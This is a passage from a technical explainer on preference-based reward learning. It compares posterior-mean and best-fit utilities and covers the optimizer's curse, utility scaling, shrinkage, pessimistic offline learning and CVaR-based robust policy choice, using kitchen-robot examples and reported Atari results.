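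Their gridworld experiments are harder to dismiss, because the true weights came from a normal prior and the learners used that same prior. Across four settings, policies based on the mode fell short of the expert's value by 0.16 to 0.77, and policies based on the mean by 0.50 to 2.21. The mean did worse in every setting. The exact mean of a correct posterior can't do worse on average, so the cause must be the noise model, the sampler or chance. The sampler is a plausible cause. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tried Ramachandran and Amir's method and found that its starting point mattered most. It improved only slightly on the reward function it started from, whereas the results of a sampler that has run long enough shouldn't depend on the start. In practice, a mode that an optimiser can find reliably may be better than a badly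 estimated mean.

The experiments by Wirth and colleagues with trajectory comparisons also had mixed results. The mean was among the best methods at balancing a bicycle, but the most likely sample did better at swinging up a pendulum. The estimated utility also determined which trajectories the simulated person compared next, so the results depended on both how well each method gathered information and how well it used that information.

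After enough good questions, the mean utility and the most plausible weights should lead to the same choice. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that searched for a simulated user's favourite among 1,000 items when a tenth of the user's answers were wrong. A Bayesian program recommended the item with the highest expected utility. A much faster one considered only the weights that contradicted the fewest answers, or nearly the fewest, and stopped when the same item was best under all of them. Both found the favourite at least 97% of the time. Both kept asking until little doubt remained, so the mean and the most plausible weights could hardly have favoured different items.

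### Average the outputs, not the parameters

If a neural network represents the utility, the learner can't get the mean utility by averaging the network's parameters. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b gives U = x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging these settings gives a = b = 0, which assigns every trajectory a utility of zero. Large networks have many such duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of parameters without changing the output.

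The learner has to run each sampled network on the trajectory and average the scores. Christiano and colleagues averaged their ensemble's outputs this way. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a network, froze everything except the last layer, and sampled that layer's weights from a Bradley–Terry posterior based on trajectory comparisons. The utility is linear in these weights, the only ones still treated as uncertain, so the learner can compute the average utility from their mean alone. Drawing 100,000 samples took five minutes on a laptop.

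However, the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the frozen features. If those features are the same for the kitchen rug and bare tiles, no setting of the last layer can represent a person's dislike of wheels on the rug.

### Four conditions besides a common scale

Average utility is enough only if the learner is not meant to avoid uncertainty about the utility for its own sake. If w could be 6 or 36, a cautious designer might accept a slightly lower average to avoid the one-in-ten chance of a very bad result. Brown, in a doctoral dissertation, derived an algorithm that balances risk against expected return in this way. The utilities should already reflect the person's own dislike of gambles, however, such as a preference for a guaranteed middling crossing over an even chance of a great or an awful one.

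The theorem also applies only to a final choice, with no further chance to learn. A learner that can still ask questions may gain from trying a policy with a lower average utility. Akrour and colleagues therefore choose each new demonstration to maximise the expected utility of whichever of two demonstrations the person will prefer, given what their answer would reveal.

The posterior has to be right. If H1 has probability p, G's average utility is 3p − 4(1 − p), which exceeds S's when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The correct value of p in the example is 0.6, so a fairly small overestimate would change the choice. In the earlier case with four comparisons, an ensemble gave the leading hypothesis a probability of 74% when the posterior gave it 58%, and an error of that size here would make the learner choose G. With a correct posterior, the learner can also take the highest average utility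 at face value, whereas the highest of many noisy best-fit scores tends to be too high.

No comparison tested the rug weight, so it keeps its prior mean. If that mean is zero, the rug has the same mean utility as bare floor. Treating the rug this way is right for maximising expected utility, but only if the designer believed the prior and didn't choose it for convenience.

Finally, uncertainty about the transition rule has to be independent of uncertainty about the utility. So far the spill rate has been known, but suppose the floor is equally likely to be tile or wood. On tile, a fast crossing causes 0.2 spills on average, each with a penalty of 6. On wood, it causes 0.8 spills on average, each with a penalty of 12. The average total penalty is half of 1.2 + 9.6, or 5.4, so moving fast scores −10.4 and the robot should move slowly. Multiplying the average number of spills by the average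 penalty per spill gives only 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and a score of −9.5. This score is too high because spills are more frequent on wood, where each one has a larger penalty.

If uncertainty about the utility is independent of uncertainty about the transitions, the learner can still use the mean utility, but it can't simply use the mean transition rule. For example, a robot that is equally likely to be one that never spills or one that spills on 20% of fast moves has a 66% chance of making five fast moves without a spill. Under the mean rule, which has a 10% chance of a spill on each fast move, the chance is 59%. The mean rule also leaves out the robot's ability to learn from an early spill that it should slow down. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, who assume known transitions, remark that keeping a posterior over environments is often manageable, but finding the best policy under it is harder.

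### Whose unit?

Suppose we rescale the utilities of S and G so that, under each hypothesis, the worse policy has utility 0 and the better one has 1. S then has utility 0 under H1 and 1 under H2, while G has 1 under H1 and 0 under H2. G has the higher average utility, at 0.6 compared with 0.4 for S. The rescaling doesn't change either hypothesis's probability or how the policies rank under it.

Adding a constant to every utility under one hypothesis would not have changed the choice, because it adds the same amount to both policies' averages. Dividing H1's utilities by 2 and H2's by 5 causes the problem, because it removes the information that more is at stake under H2. With only two policies, putting every hypothesis on a 0-to-1 scale makes each policy's average equal to the total probability of the hypotheses that rank it higher.

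With more policies, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Adding a policy with utility −7 under H1 and −4 under H2 widens H1's range to −7 to 3, so S gets 0.8 under H1 instead of 0. Its average rises to 0.88 and it beats G, which stays at 0.6.

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, pointed out that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on how each function is represented, and used the axioms of decision theory to examine when such averages make sense. Even a person's choices between gambles don't determine the scale of their utility function, so averaging several hypotheses about it requires a way to compare the size of a unit under each.

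Methods usually fix this with a convention. Akrour and colleagues normalise the weight vectors, and Escamocher and colleagues use non-negative weights that add up to one. Wirth and colleagues use a normal prior with the same variance for every weight, so before any comparisons, the typical length of a weight vector is the same in every direction. The choice of convention can affect what the robot does. Suppose w is equally likely to be 6 or 20, so that the weights for moves and spills are proportional to (−1, −6) or (−1, −20). The robot should move slowly if the averaged weights make a spill worse than ten moves.

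| How the scale is fixed | Cost of a spill, in moves | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A move always costs 1 | 13.0 | slow |
| Sizes of the weights add up to 1 | 9.5 | fast |
| Weight vectors have length 1, counting spills | 9.3 | fast |
| Weight vectors have length 1, counting drops (ten per spill) | 10.8 | slow |

The last two rows use the same rule and differ only in whether the designer counted spills or drops, which surely shouldn't affect how fast the robot moves.

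The noise in the person's comparisons is a better basis for the scale. Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds with β = 1 under both hypotheses, and that S and G each always produce the same trajectory. The person would then pick G's trajectory 88% of the time under H1 and S's 99.3% of the time under H2. After the 0-to-1 rescaling, both figures would be 73%. Because rescaling changes these predictions, the same comparisons would generally have given the rescaled hypotheses different probabilities from the original ones. A learner that uses the noise to set the scale therefore shouldn't rescale afterwards.

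Christiano and colleagues rescaled each network in their ensemble before averaging, so that every network had similar influence regardless of the size of its utility differences. This may have discarded information about how much was at stake. But when a network fits all its comparisons perfectly, its scale can grow almost without limit, and without rescaling it could dominate the average.

Using the noise as a unit also requires the person to be equally reliable under every hypothesis. Brown and colleagues fix β in advance. If β could differ between hypotheses, the scale would be arbitrary again. Consistent answers don't always mean that a difference is important. A person may reliably notice a trivial difference, such as a slightly crooked path, and hesitate over an important one that is hard to judge from a video.

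Another justification is that something matters equally under every hypothesis. If the person's time is worth the same to them however much they mind spills, then a move should reduce utility by one unit under every hypothesis, and the top row of the table is right. Comparisons without noise could never confirm this judgement about the person. It is at least plausible when the hypotheses are about a single person, but harder to defend when they are rival ethical theories. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* (2021) lists trading off "competing but incomparable reward functions" among the technical complications of training agents to act on several such theories at once.

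Even without a convincing unit of utility, the designer can check how much the choice of policy depends on the unit. S remains better than G unless the utility differences under H1 are scaled up by more than two thirds relative to those under H2.

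## Does a best-fit utility favour policies it knows little about?

An optimiser that uses a single fitted utility picks the policy with the highest score. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the fit overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which. If the fit's errors are larger for some policies than for others, the highest-scoring policy may well be among those with the largest errors.

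### The winning estimate is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that option's estimate equals its true value on average. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value, and the recommended option can't be worth more than that.

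Suppose ten policies all have a true utility of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average. With a hundred such policies it is 2.51. In both cases the highest estimate is far too high, but choosing that policy does no harm because all the policies are equally good. The error matters only to someone who relies on the estimate itself, for example to decide whether the robot is good enough to use.

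Picking the wrong policy is a separate problem. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for both problems in a case with three options, whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
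| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the analyst picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses about 0.32 units on average. A faulty simulation had put the overestimate at 0.22 for this gap, and the correction shows that the optimiser's curse fades more slowly as the gap grows than the 2006 paper reported.

Correcting for the curse wouldn't recover those 0.32 units. The three estimates are equally noisy, so an analyst with the same prior expectations for each option should adjust them all by the same rule, which keeps them in the same order.

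### Unequal errors change the order

Now suppose the estimates differ in quality. Before seeing any data, the learner expects each policy's utility to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Policy A has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Policy B has an estimate of 1.5, but with an error of standard deviation 1.5. The posterior mean for an estimate x with error σ is

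x / (1 + σ²),

which gives 0.80 for A and 0.46 for B. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisy ones further. B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice, with a 64% chance of having the higher true utility.

This happens systematically when there are many policies. Suppose half of them have errors like A's and half have errors like B's, and their true utilities all come from the same prior. About 1.3% of the well-measured policies will have estimates above 2.5, compared with 8.3% of the poorly measured ones, so most policies at the top of the ranking will be ones the learner knows little about. At an estimate of exactly 2.5, a well-measured policy has a posterior mean of 2.0, while a poorly measured one has a posterior mean of only 0.77.

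Raw estimates don't always favour the uncertain policy, though. If A's estimate were −1.0 and B's −1.5, shrinkage would give −0.80 and −0.46, so A would have the higher raw estimate but B the higher posterior mean. Noise can push an estimate up or down, but an optimiser with many policies to choose from mostly picks ones whose estimates are too high, because it discards the policies that look bad.

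If the prior and the noise model are right, the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction, because the posterior already accounts for all the data behind the choice. One way to get the prior is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which infers it from the spread of the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote one of two overlapping papers, notes that both used this method. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after picking a winner.

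### Many policies, one fitted utility

So far each policy has had its own independent error. In preference-based reinforcement learning, all the policies get their scores from the same fitted utility, so their errors are related. With a linear utility, if θ̂ is the best fit and θ* the truth, the score of a policy with average features ψ(π) is wrong by

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀψ(π).

The curse is weaker when policies have similar features, because their errors are then similar and the error they share doesn't affect the choice between them. If the errors of the ten equally good policies had a correlation of 0.9, the winner's average overestimate would fall from 1.54 to 0.49.

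The order can still change when the comparisons cover some features better than others. Suppose policy A collects one unit of a feature that many comparisons tested, and policy B collects one unit of a feature that few tested. If the estimated weights are 1.0 for A's feature and 1.5 for B's, with the same errors as before, the policies' scores are also unchanged. The *plug-in policy*, which is optimal for the best-fit utility, is then B, while the Bayes policy is A.

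An optimiser can also choose among far more than ten policies, and many small errors can add up. Suppose there are 100 features, and the robot can achieve any vector of average features with length at most 1. The true weight vector has length 1, and each weight's estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The estimated weight vector then has length about 1.41. The plug-in policy's average feature vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the estimated weights, so its estimated utility is about 1.41, but its true utility is only about 0.71. The best possible policy would have a true utility of 1.

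The robot loses 0.29 units because it has too few comparisons, and averaging over the posterior would not reduce that loss if the prior treats all directions alike and its typical vector length matches the true one. The posterior mean is then half the estimated vector. It has the same direction, so it leads to the same policy, now with an accurate score of 0.71. Averaging changes the choice of policy only when some directions are more uncertain than others, under the prior or the data.

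*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well, so a utility's accuracy on the training comparisons is not much protection. As a precaution, the designer can score the finished policy with a second utility, fitted to fresh comparisons. This guards against errors that arose by chance, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a biased model still gives biased evaluations, even with separate data for every step. For example, if both utilities leave out the rug, both will overrate a policy that drives over it.

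### A penalty on the weights does the work of a prior

A designer can get shrinkage without computing the full posterior, because a ridge penalty finds the posterior's peak under a normal prior centred on zero. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains the equivalence using the case where the errors are also normally distributed. In that case the peak is also the posterior mean, so the penalised fit leads to the Bayes policy.

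The penalty has to be the right size, however. If the prior variance is 1/λ, an estimate x with error σ shrinks to x/(1 + λσ²). With λ = 1, this gives the earlier values of 0.80 for A and 0.46 for B. With λ = 0.1, it gives 0.98 and 1.22, so B still ranks higher. A ranks above B only when λ is greater than about 0.27. A designer who adds a tiny penalty just to keep training stable may therefore get almost none of the benefit.

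With Bradley–Terry answers, the posterior isn't exactly normal, but its peak and mean are often close. In the earlier case where the person preferred the higher trajectory all four times, the peak is at 1.04 and the mean is 1.10 with a standard normal prior. Without a prior, the best fit is infinite, so using a prior matters far more in this case than choosing between the peak and the mean.

The prior can be centred somewhere other than zero. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the designer supplies a rough reward function and the comparisons train a correction to it. The derivation uses a normal prior centred on the designer's function, although the implementation limits the correction with a squashing function instead of a squared penalty. For language models, *MaPPO* (2025) adds prior information from a reward model to a maximum-likelihood method for training on comparisons. It improved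 on the corresponding baselines in every setting reported, even with low-quality reward models. This is evidence for using a prior, but it doesn't show whether averaging over a posterior would do better, because MaPPO also optimises for a single most probable solution.

Any penalty, however small, gives an untested feature like the rug a weight of zero, so the risk comes from features that only a few comparisons tested. A small penalty leaves their noisy weights almost unchanged. Neural networks are less predictable. With no data on some behaviour, a network's score for it depends on how the network was initialised and how it generalises, and a powerful optimiser will search for behaviours that happen to score highly. Over-optimisation in language models is a well-known example.

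### Is maximum likelihood "more optimistic"?

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues describe direct maximum likelihood as "more optimistic in the sense that it disregards the uncertainty", which is partly right. Wirth's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the remark word for word.

A deliberately optimistic learner adds a bonus to the score of behaviour it is uncertain about. Elsewhere in the thesis, Wirth does this by adding a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the mean utility of each state. Maximum likelihood adds no such bonus. If a policy is chosen in advance and the errors are normal, its score is as likely to be too low as too high. The score tends to be too high only when an optimiser has selected the policy for scoring highest.

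With few comparisons, a best-fit utility is better described as extreme than as optimistic. If the true θ in the four-comparison case is 1, there is a 29% chance that the person prefers the higher trajectory all four times, which makes the best fit infinite. This can make a robot too cautious as easily as too bold. In the kitchen example, the infinite spill penalty keeps the robot slow even if the person barely minds a spill.

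The posterior mean is not cautious either, since it too ignores how widely the candidate utilities spread. It differs from the best fit by staying closer to the prior when the evidence is weak. This can matter a great deal, and Zhu and colleagues proved that the plug-in policy can fail when coverage is poor, meaning that the compared trajectories represent some policies badly. But staying closer to the prior corrects for noise without penalising uncertainty.

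### A direct comparison from 2016

Wirth and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the weights of a linear utility, using the same policy-search algorithm for each. Two used posterior samples, taking either the most likely sample or the average of them all. The third used a linear programme to find the weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the total lead of the preferred trajectories, with negative leads counted double. Solving the programme took less than a tenth of a second, while the sampling took 80 to 150 seconds.

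In each iteration the robot produced ten trajectories. A simulated person compared two pairs in the first iteration and one pair in each later iteration, always preferring the trajectory with the higher true total reward. Each method had 20 trials per task.

| Task | Iterations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around a small grid | about 25 | Linear programme best |
| Balancing a bicycle | 25 | Linear programme and posterior mean nearly level, ahead of the most likely sample |
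| Swinging up a pendulum | 40 | Most likely sample converged fastest, posterior mean did worst |

On the pendulum, the linear programme was the first of the three methods to plateau, at a total reward of about −1,900, which all three had difficulty exceeding. For lack of time, only the linear programme was run on a fourth task.

If the curse were the main problem, the posterior mean should have done well throughout. But the comparison wasn't a clean test, because the most likely sample is a poor stand-in for a best-fit utility. The pendulum utility had 700 weights, and 41 comparisons can inform at most 41 directions in the space of weights. In the other 659 or more, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the average over many samples is close to zero while any single sample has random values. The most likely sample therefore gave random utilities to behaviour that the comparisons had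 not tested, yet it still performed better.

Those random values may even have helped, by pushing the robot to try different things. Wirth's thesis notes that a robot can't reach parts of the pendulum task without already having a good policy. Some later methods use such randomness on purpose. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), for example, adds noise to the fitting problem so that each solution is an approximate sample from the posterior. But when Wirth explicitly rewarded the pendulum robot for exploring uncertain states, it learned only slightly faster, so exploration may not be the explanation.

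The three methods also learned from different comparisons, and Wirth and colleagues had tuned the width of the prior by hand on these same tasks. The person never made a mistake, so the experiment didn't test noisy answers, where shrinkage should help most. The results show that a point estimate requiring little computation can match or beat a posterior average in a complete learning loop, at least on small tasks like these, but not which of the two would pick the better policy from the same answers.

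The paper left noisy answers to future work, and Wirth's thesis tested them with a smoother noise model and 30 trials per setting. In the pendulum task, Wirth added random errors to the total rewards before the simulated person compared them. With the largest errors, the robot needed many more comparisons but still learned. In a noisy version of the bicycle task, the median run beat *Programming by Feedback*, but the worst quarter of runs had trouble converging. All of these runs used the posterior mean, with or without the bonus for uncertainty, so they don't show whether the most likely sample would have done worse.

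Another chapter of the thesis suggests how much the missing test matters. Wirth used human annotators' notes to train a program to evaluate chess positions, and it played worse than a hand-tuned one. When Wirth removed every comparison that disagreed with the hand-tuned evaluation, the learner recovered that evaluation even from a tenth of the remaining data, so the main obstacle was noise in the human judgements.

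### Learning Atari games from the same answers

Experiments on Atari games come closer to a fair test, because every method had the same comparisons. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) used 12 recordings of mediocre play, with every pair ranked by true score. Brown and Niekum sampled utilities from the posterior and trained one policy on their average and another on the most probable sample. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with features from a differently trained network. Both papers also quote results for T-REX, an earlier method that fits a whole network by maximum likelihood. The table gives average scores over 30 games.

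| Game | Mean (2019) | Most probable (2019) | Mean (2020) | Most probable (2020) | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

The most probable utility did better than the mean in four games out of five in 2019, but the mean did better in three in 2020. Several of the differences are tiny, and 30 games with one trained policy don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. In Beam Rider, the new features raised the mean's score more than sixfold, a much larger effect than switching between the mean and the most probable utility in either year.

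The 2019 experiment used a uniform prior over weight vectors of a fixed size, so the most probable utility was the best fit of that size. Fixing the size stops the weights from growing without limit, but it doesn't shrink poorly tested weights more than well-tested ones. T-REX is harder to compare, because it also squashes its rewards before training the policy.

The same papers show that even a posterior mean can favour a policy whose utility is very uncertain. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues scored a policy that does nothing. Its posterior mean utility was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, although the idle policy's true score was 0 and the trained policy's was 2,587. Doing nothing kept the game running for almost 100,000 steps, compared with about 3,000 for the trained policy, so even a slightly positive utility per step added up to a high total.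 The uncertainty added up too, and one in twenty of the sampled utilities gave the idle policy a total below −1,557.

The gap was wider still in Breakout, where Brown and Niekum's policy trained on the mean utility had a posterior mean of 88, while a policy that never released the ball had one of 6,256. The optimiser had missed a policy with a posterior mean about 70 times higher, which was fortunate because that policy's true score was zero. Averaging over a posterior is unreliable if the posterior is wrong, and this one didn't reflect the fact that a player can't score without releasing the ball.

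In the 2020 version of Breakout, Brown and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding two recordings to the original 12. They ranked a recording of the policy trained on the most probable utility above all the others, and a recording of the idle policy below them. The idle policy's posterior mean fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the good policy's rose from 98.2 to 606.8.

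## Should the learner avoid what it is uncertain about?

Brown and colleagues could correct the Breakout mistake because they could still add recordings. But designers often have to choose a final policy using a fixed set of comparisons. Researchers call this offline learning, and many recommend *pessimism*, which means scoring each policy by a low plausible value of its utility instead of its best-fit or average value. A policy then scores well only if the comparisons give good evidence that its utility is high.

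### A mistake that more data doesn't correct

Zhu and colleagues argue for pessimism with a one-step problem in which the plug-in policy keeps failing however many comparisons there are. In a kitchen version of this problem, the robot can cross the rug or go round it, and it can bring a napkin or not. Crossing the rug lowers the person's utility by 1 and a napkin raises it by 0.1, so the robot should go round and bring a napkin. Of the N comparisons, N − 1 compare crossing the rug with and without a napkin. Only the remaining one tests the rug, by comparing crossing with going round, both without a napkin.

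If the person answers according to Bradley–Terry, they have a 27% chance of picking the rug in that one comparison. If they do, the best fit makes the rug's weight about as large as the model allows, and the plug-in policy crosses the rug with a napkin, losing 1 unit. Further comparisons of the first kind measure the napkin's weight more precisely but give no information about the rug, so the expected loss is about 0.27 when N is large. Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every N above 1, although the written proof assumes N above 500.

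This is consistent with their bound on the error of the best fit. Only one comparison in N tested the rug, so a badly wrong rug weight adds almost nothing to that error.

Averaging over the posterior wouldn't prevent the mistake. With a standard normal prior on the rug's weight, one answer in favour of the rug gives a posterior mean of 0.41, so the Bayes policy crosses the rug too.

The example is artificial, because few people would collect 10,000 comparisons with only one about the rug. But a real data set has many features, and some of them may differ between the two trajectories in only a handful of comparisons.

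### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible utility

The remedy starts from the full form of the error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ f, where f = C · √((k + ln(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB²).

Here Σ is the covariance of feature differences, k is the number of features, B is the maximum length allowed for the weight vector, and C is a constant. γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the utility differences that the model allows. λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible when the comparisons miss some direction entirely.

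The *confidence set* contains every weight vector θ that lies within this distance f of the best fit. It is narrow in directions that many comparisons tested and long in the others. The pessimistic score of a policy is the lowest utility that any θ in the set gives it, measured from a fixed reference vector v. Ignoring the limit on the length of θ, this works out as

θ̂ᵀ(ψ(π) − v) − f · √((ψ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(ψ(π) − v)).

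The first term is the best-fit score and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. The learner picks the policy with the highest total.

Suppose N is 10,000, f is 0.03, v is zero, and the person picked the rug in the one comparison that tested it. Zhu and colleagues limit the weight vector to length 2 and require its entries to add up to zero, which makes the best-fit rug weight about 1.36. (A third feature, which is zero for all four options, takes up the rest of the sum.)

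| Option | True utility | Best-fit score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug, napkin | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| Rug, no napkin | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| Round, no napkin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round, napkin | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The pessimistic policy chooses the right option, even though no comparison included it. That option's only non-zero feature is the napkin, which thousands of comparisons tested. The penalty for the rug stays at about 3 however large N becomes, because f shrinks at the same rate as the rug's coverage worsens.

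The general guarantee follows from a short argument. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true utility is at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's pessimistic score, because the learner picked the highest. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the best policy's true utility and its pessimistic score, and this gap is at most twice the best policy's penalty:

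loss ≤ 2f · √((ψ(π*) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(ψ(π*) − v)).

So the comparisons have to cover the best policy, but they need not cover bad ones. The plug-in policy lacks this protection, because overestimating any poorly covered policy can put that policy at the top of the ranking. If the square root stays bounded as comparisons accumulate, the pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to 1/√N. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. They simulated the four-option example 100 times at each of several sizes, from 10 to 500 comparisons, and found that the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero while the plug-in policy's did not.

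The guarantee also depends on v. With v at zero, the scores in the table are relative to going round without a napkin. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which in their own example is crossing the rug without a napkin. Relative to that, adding a napkin has a pessimistic score of 0.07, while going round carries a penalty of 3. The pessimistic policy then crosses the rug with a napkin whatever the person answered about the rug. It loses 1 unit every time, while the plug-in policy loses 0.27 on average. The theorem still holds, but the data cover the best policy poorly relative to the new v, so the bound on the loss is too large to be useful.

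For comparisons of whole trajectories, the guarantee has the same form, with features added up over each trajectory. The learner has to know the transition rule to compute each policy's average features. Long trajectories make the bound much weaker, because their utilities can differ by more. The smallest slope γ is about 1/150 if utilities can differ by up to 5 units, and about 1/22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. N appears in the bound as γ²N, so going from 5 to 10 requires more than 20,000 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This worst-case calculation treats every comparison as if its outcome were almost certain in advance, so learners may need far fewer in practice.

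### A worst case needs a reference

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to utilities that needn't be linear or add up over steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the best-fit utility and then keeps every utility function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of it. From these it chooses the policy

π̂ = arg max_π min_U ( E_{τ∼π}[U(τ)] − E_{τ∼ref}[U(τ)] ),

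where "ref" is a known way of producing trajectories. The policy therefore maximises its worst-case advantage over the reference.

The earlier choice between the safe policy S and the gamble G shows why subtracting the reference matters. S has utility 1 under both hypotheses, while G has 3 under H1 and −4 under H2. A learner that maximises the plain worst case picks S, because its lowest utility is 1 and G's is −4. Adding 10 to every utility under H2 gives S 11 and G 6 under that hypothesis. The person's answers depend only on differences in utility, so no comparison could distinguish the new H2 from the old one. But the lowest utility is now 1 for S and 3 for G, so the learner picks G.

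Subtracting a reference cancels the constant. If S is the reference, G's advantage is 2 under H1 and −5 under H2, with or without the extra 10, so the learner stays with S. If G is the reference, S's advantage is −2 under H1 and 5 under H2, so the learner stays with G. The choice of reference can therefore decide the outcome, because under the worst-case rule the learner leaves the reference only for a policy that is at least as good under every utility in the set.

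Zhan and colleagues recommend using the behaviour that produced one of the two trajectories in each comparison. With high probability, the final policy is then at least as good as that behaviour. This guarantee is useful to a designer who wants to improve an existing system without making it worse, but it helps little if the recorded behaviour was bad.

FREEHAND can also do nearly as well as any other target policy that the comparisons cover. To measure coverage, Zhan and colleagues take each utility function in the model and divide its error about the target's average lead over the reference by its typical (root mean square) error on the compared pairs. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio. If it is 3, a utility function with a typical error of 0.1 on the compared pairs can be wrong about the target's lead by at most 0.3. If the model includes the true utility, the loss relative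 to the target is at most proportional to the coefficient divided by √N.

Covering each step separately isn't enough. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a choice of left or right. Every recorded trajectory goes left once and right once, and each choice appears in half the recordings at each step. If the person gets 1 unit of utility from each left turn and none from right turns, every recorded trajectory has utility 1. The same is true if they value only right turns. Either way they answer at random, so no number of comparisons between these trajectories can reveal whether the best policy is two lefts or two rights.

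Zhan and colleagues prove that this problem can arise even when the utility is known to be a sum over steps. In the worst case, the recordings have to cover the target's whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder than covering individual steps. If the target takes each of ten independent actions twice as often as the recorded behaviour does, it produces its full sequence 1,024 times as often. A simple utility model can reduce this requirement, because what the learner finds out about one trajectory then applies to others.

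FREEHAND is mainly theoretical because its planning step is generally hard to compute. Zhan and colleagues suggest a more practical version that replaces the strict limit on the set of utilities with a penalty. When the transition rule is unknown, they also take the worst case over plausible transition rules.

In one of their results, the learner doesn't need pessimism. People compare single actions by how well things would go if the robot acted optimally afterwards, and the algorithm takes the action with the highest best-fit score. It has a guarantee if the data cover the states that the best policy visits and all the actions available there, and if near-ties for the best action are rare.

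### Weighing the average against the bad tail

Optimising for the worst case over a confidence set gives an improbable utility as much influence as a likely one. This can make a policy far too cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use posterior probabilities to find a compromise. They argue that a car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, whereas a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

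Their measure of risk is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. To compute it for a policy, the learner calculates the policy's expected utility under each utility function sampled from the posterior, sorts the results, and averages the worst ones, for example the lowest 5%. The policy's score is then

(1 − c) · mean + c · CVaR,

where c runs from 0, which gives the Bayes policy, to 1, which considers only the tail.

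In the kitchen, suppose again that the spill penalty w is 6 with probability 0.9 and 36 with probability 0.1. Moving fast has an expected utility of −8 in the first case and −23 in the second, with a mean of −9.5. Moving slowly always gives −10. If the tail is the worst tenth of the posterior, the CVaR of moving fast is −23, and the robot moves slowly when c exceeds about 0.04. If the tail is the worst fifth, it also includes some of the milder cases, and the threshold rises to about 0.08.

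The *value at risk*, which is the value at the edge of the tail, such as the fifth percentile, is a simpler measure, but it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that edge are, and finding the policy that maximises it is computationally intractable in general. When a decision process has few enough states to list, a linear programme can find the policy with the best mix of mean and CVaR.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory machine that wears out in four stages. At each stage, the policy either replaces parts at a fairly predictable cost or does nothing, which is cheaper on average but has a small chance of a very high cost. They sampled 2,000 cost functions from a prior. The policy with the best mean across these samples never replaced anything. The policy with the best CVaR for the worst 1% always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes at the two middle stages. Policies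 in between had slightly lower expected utility than the first policy but much better CVaR.

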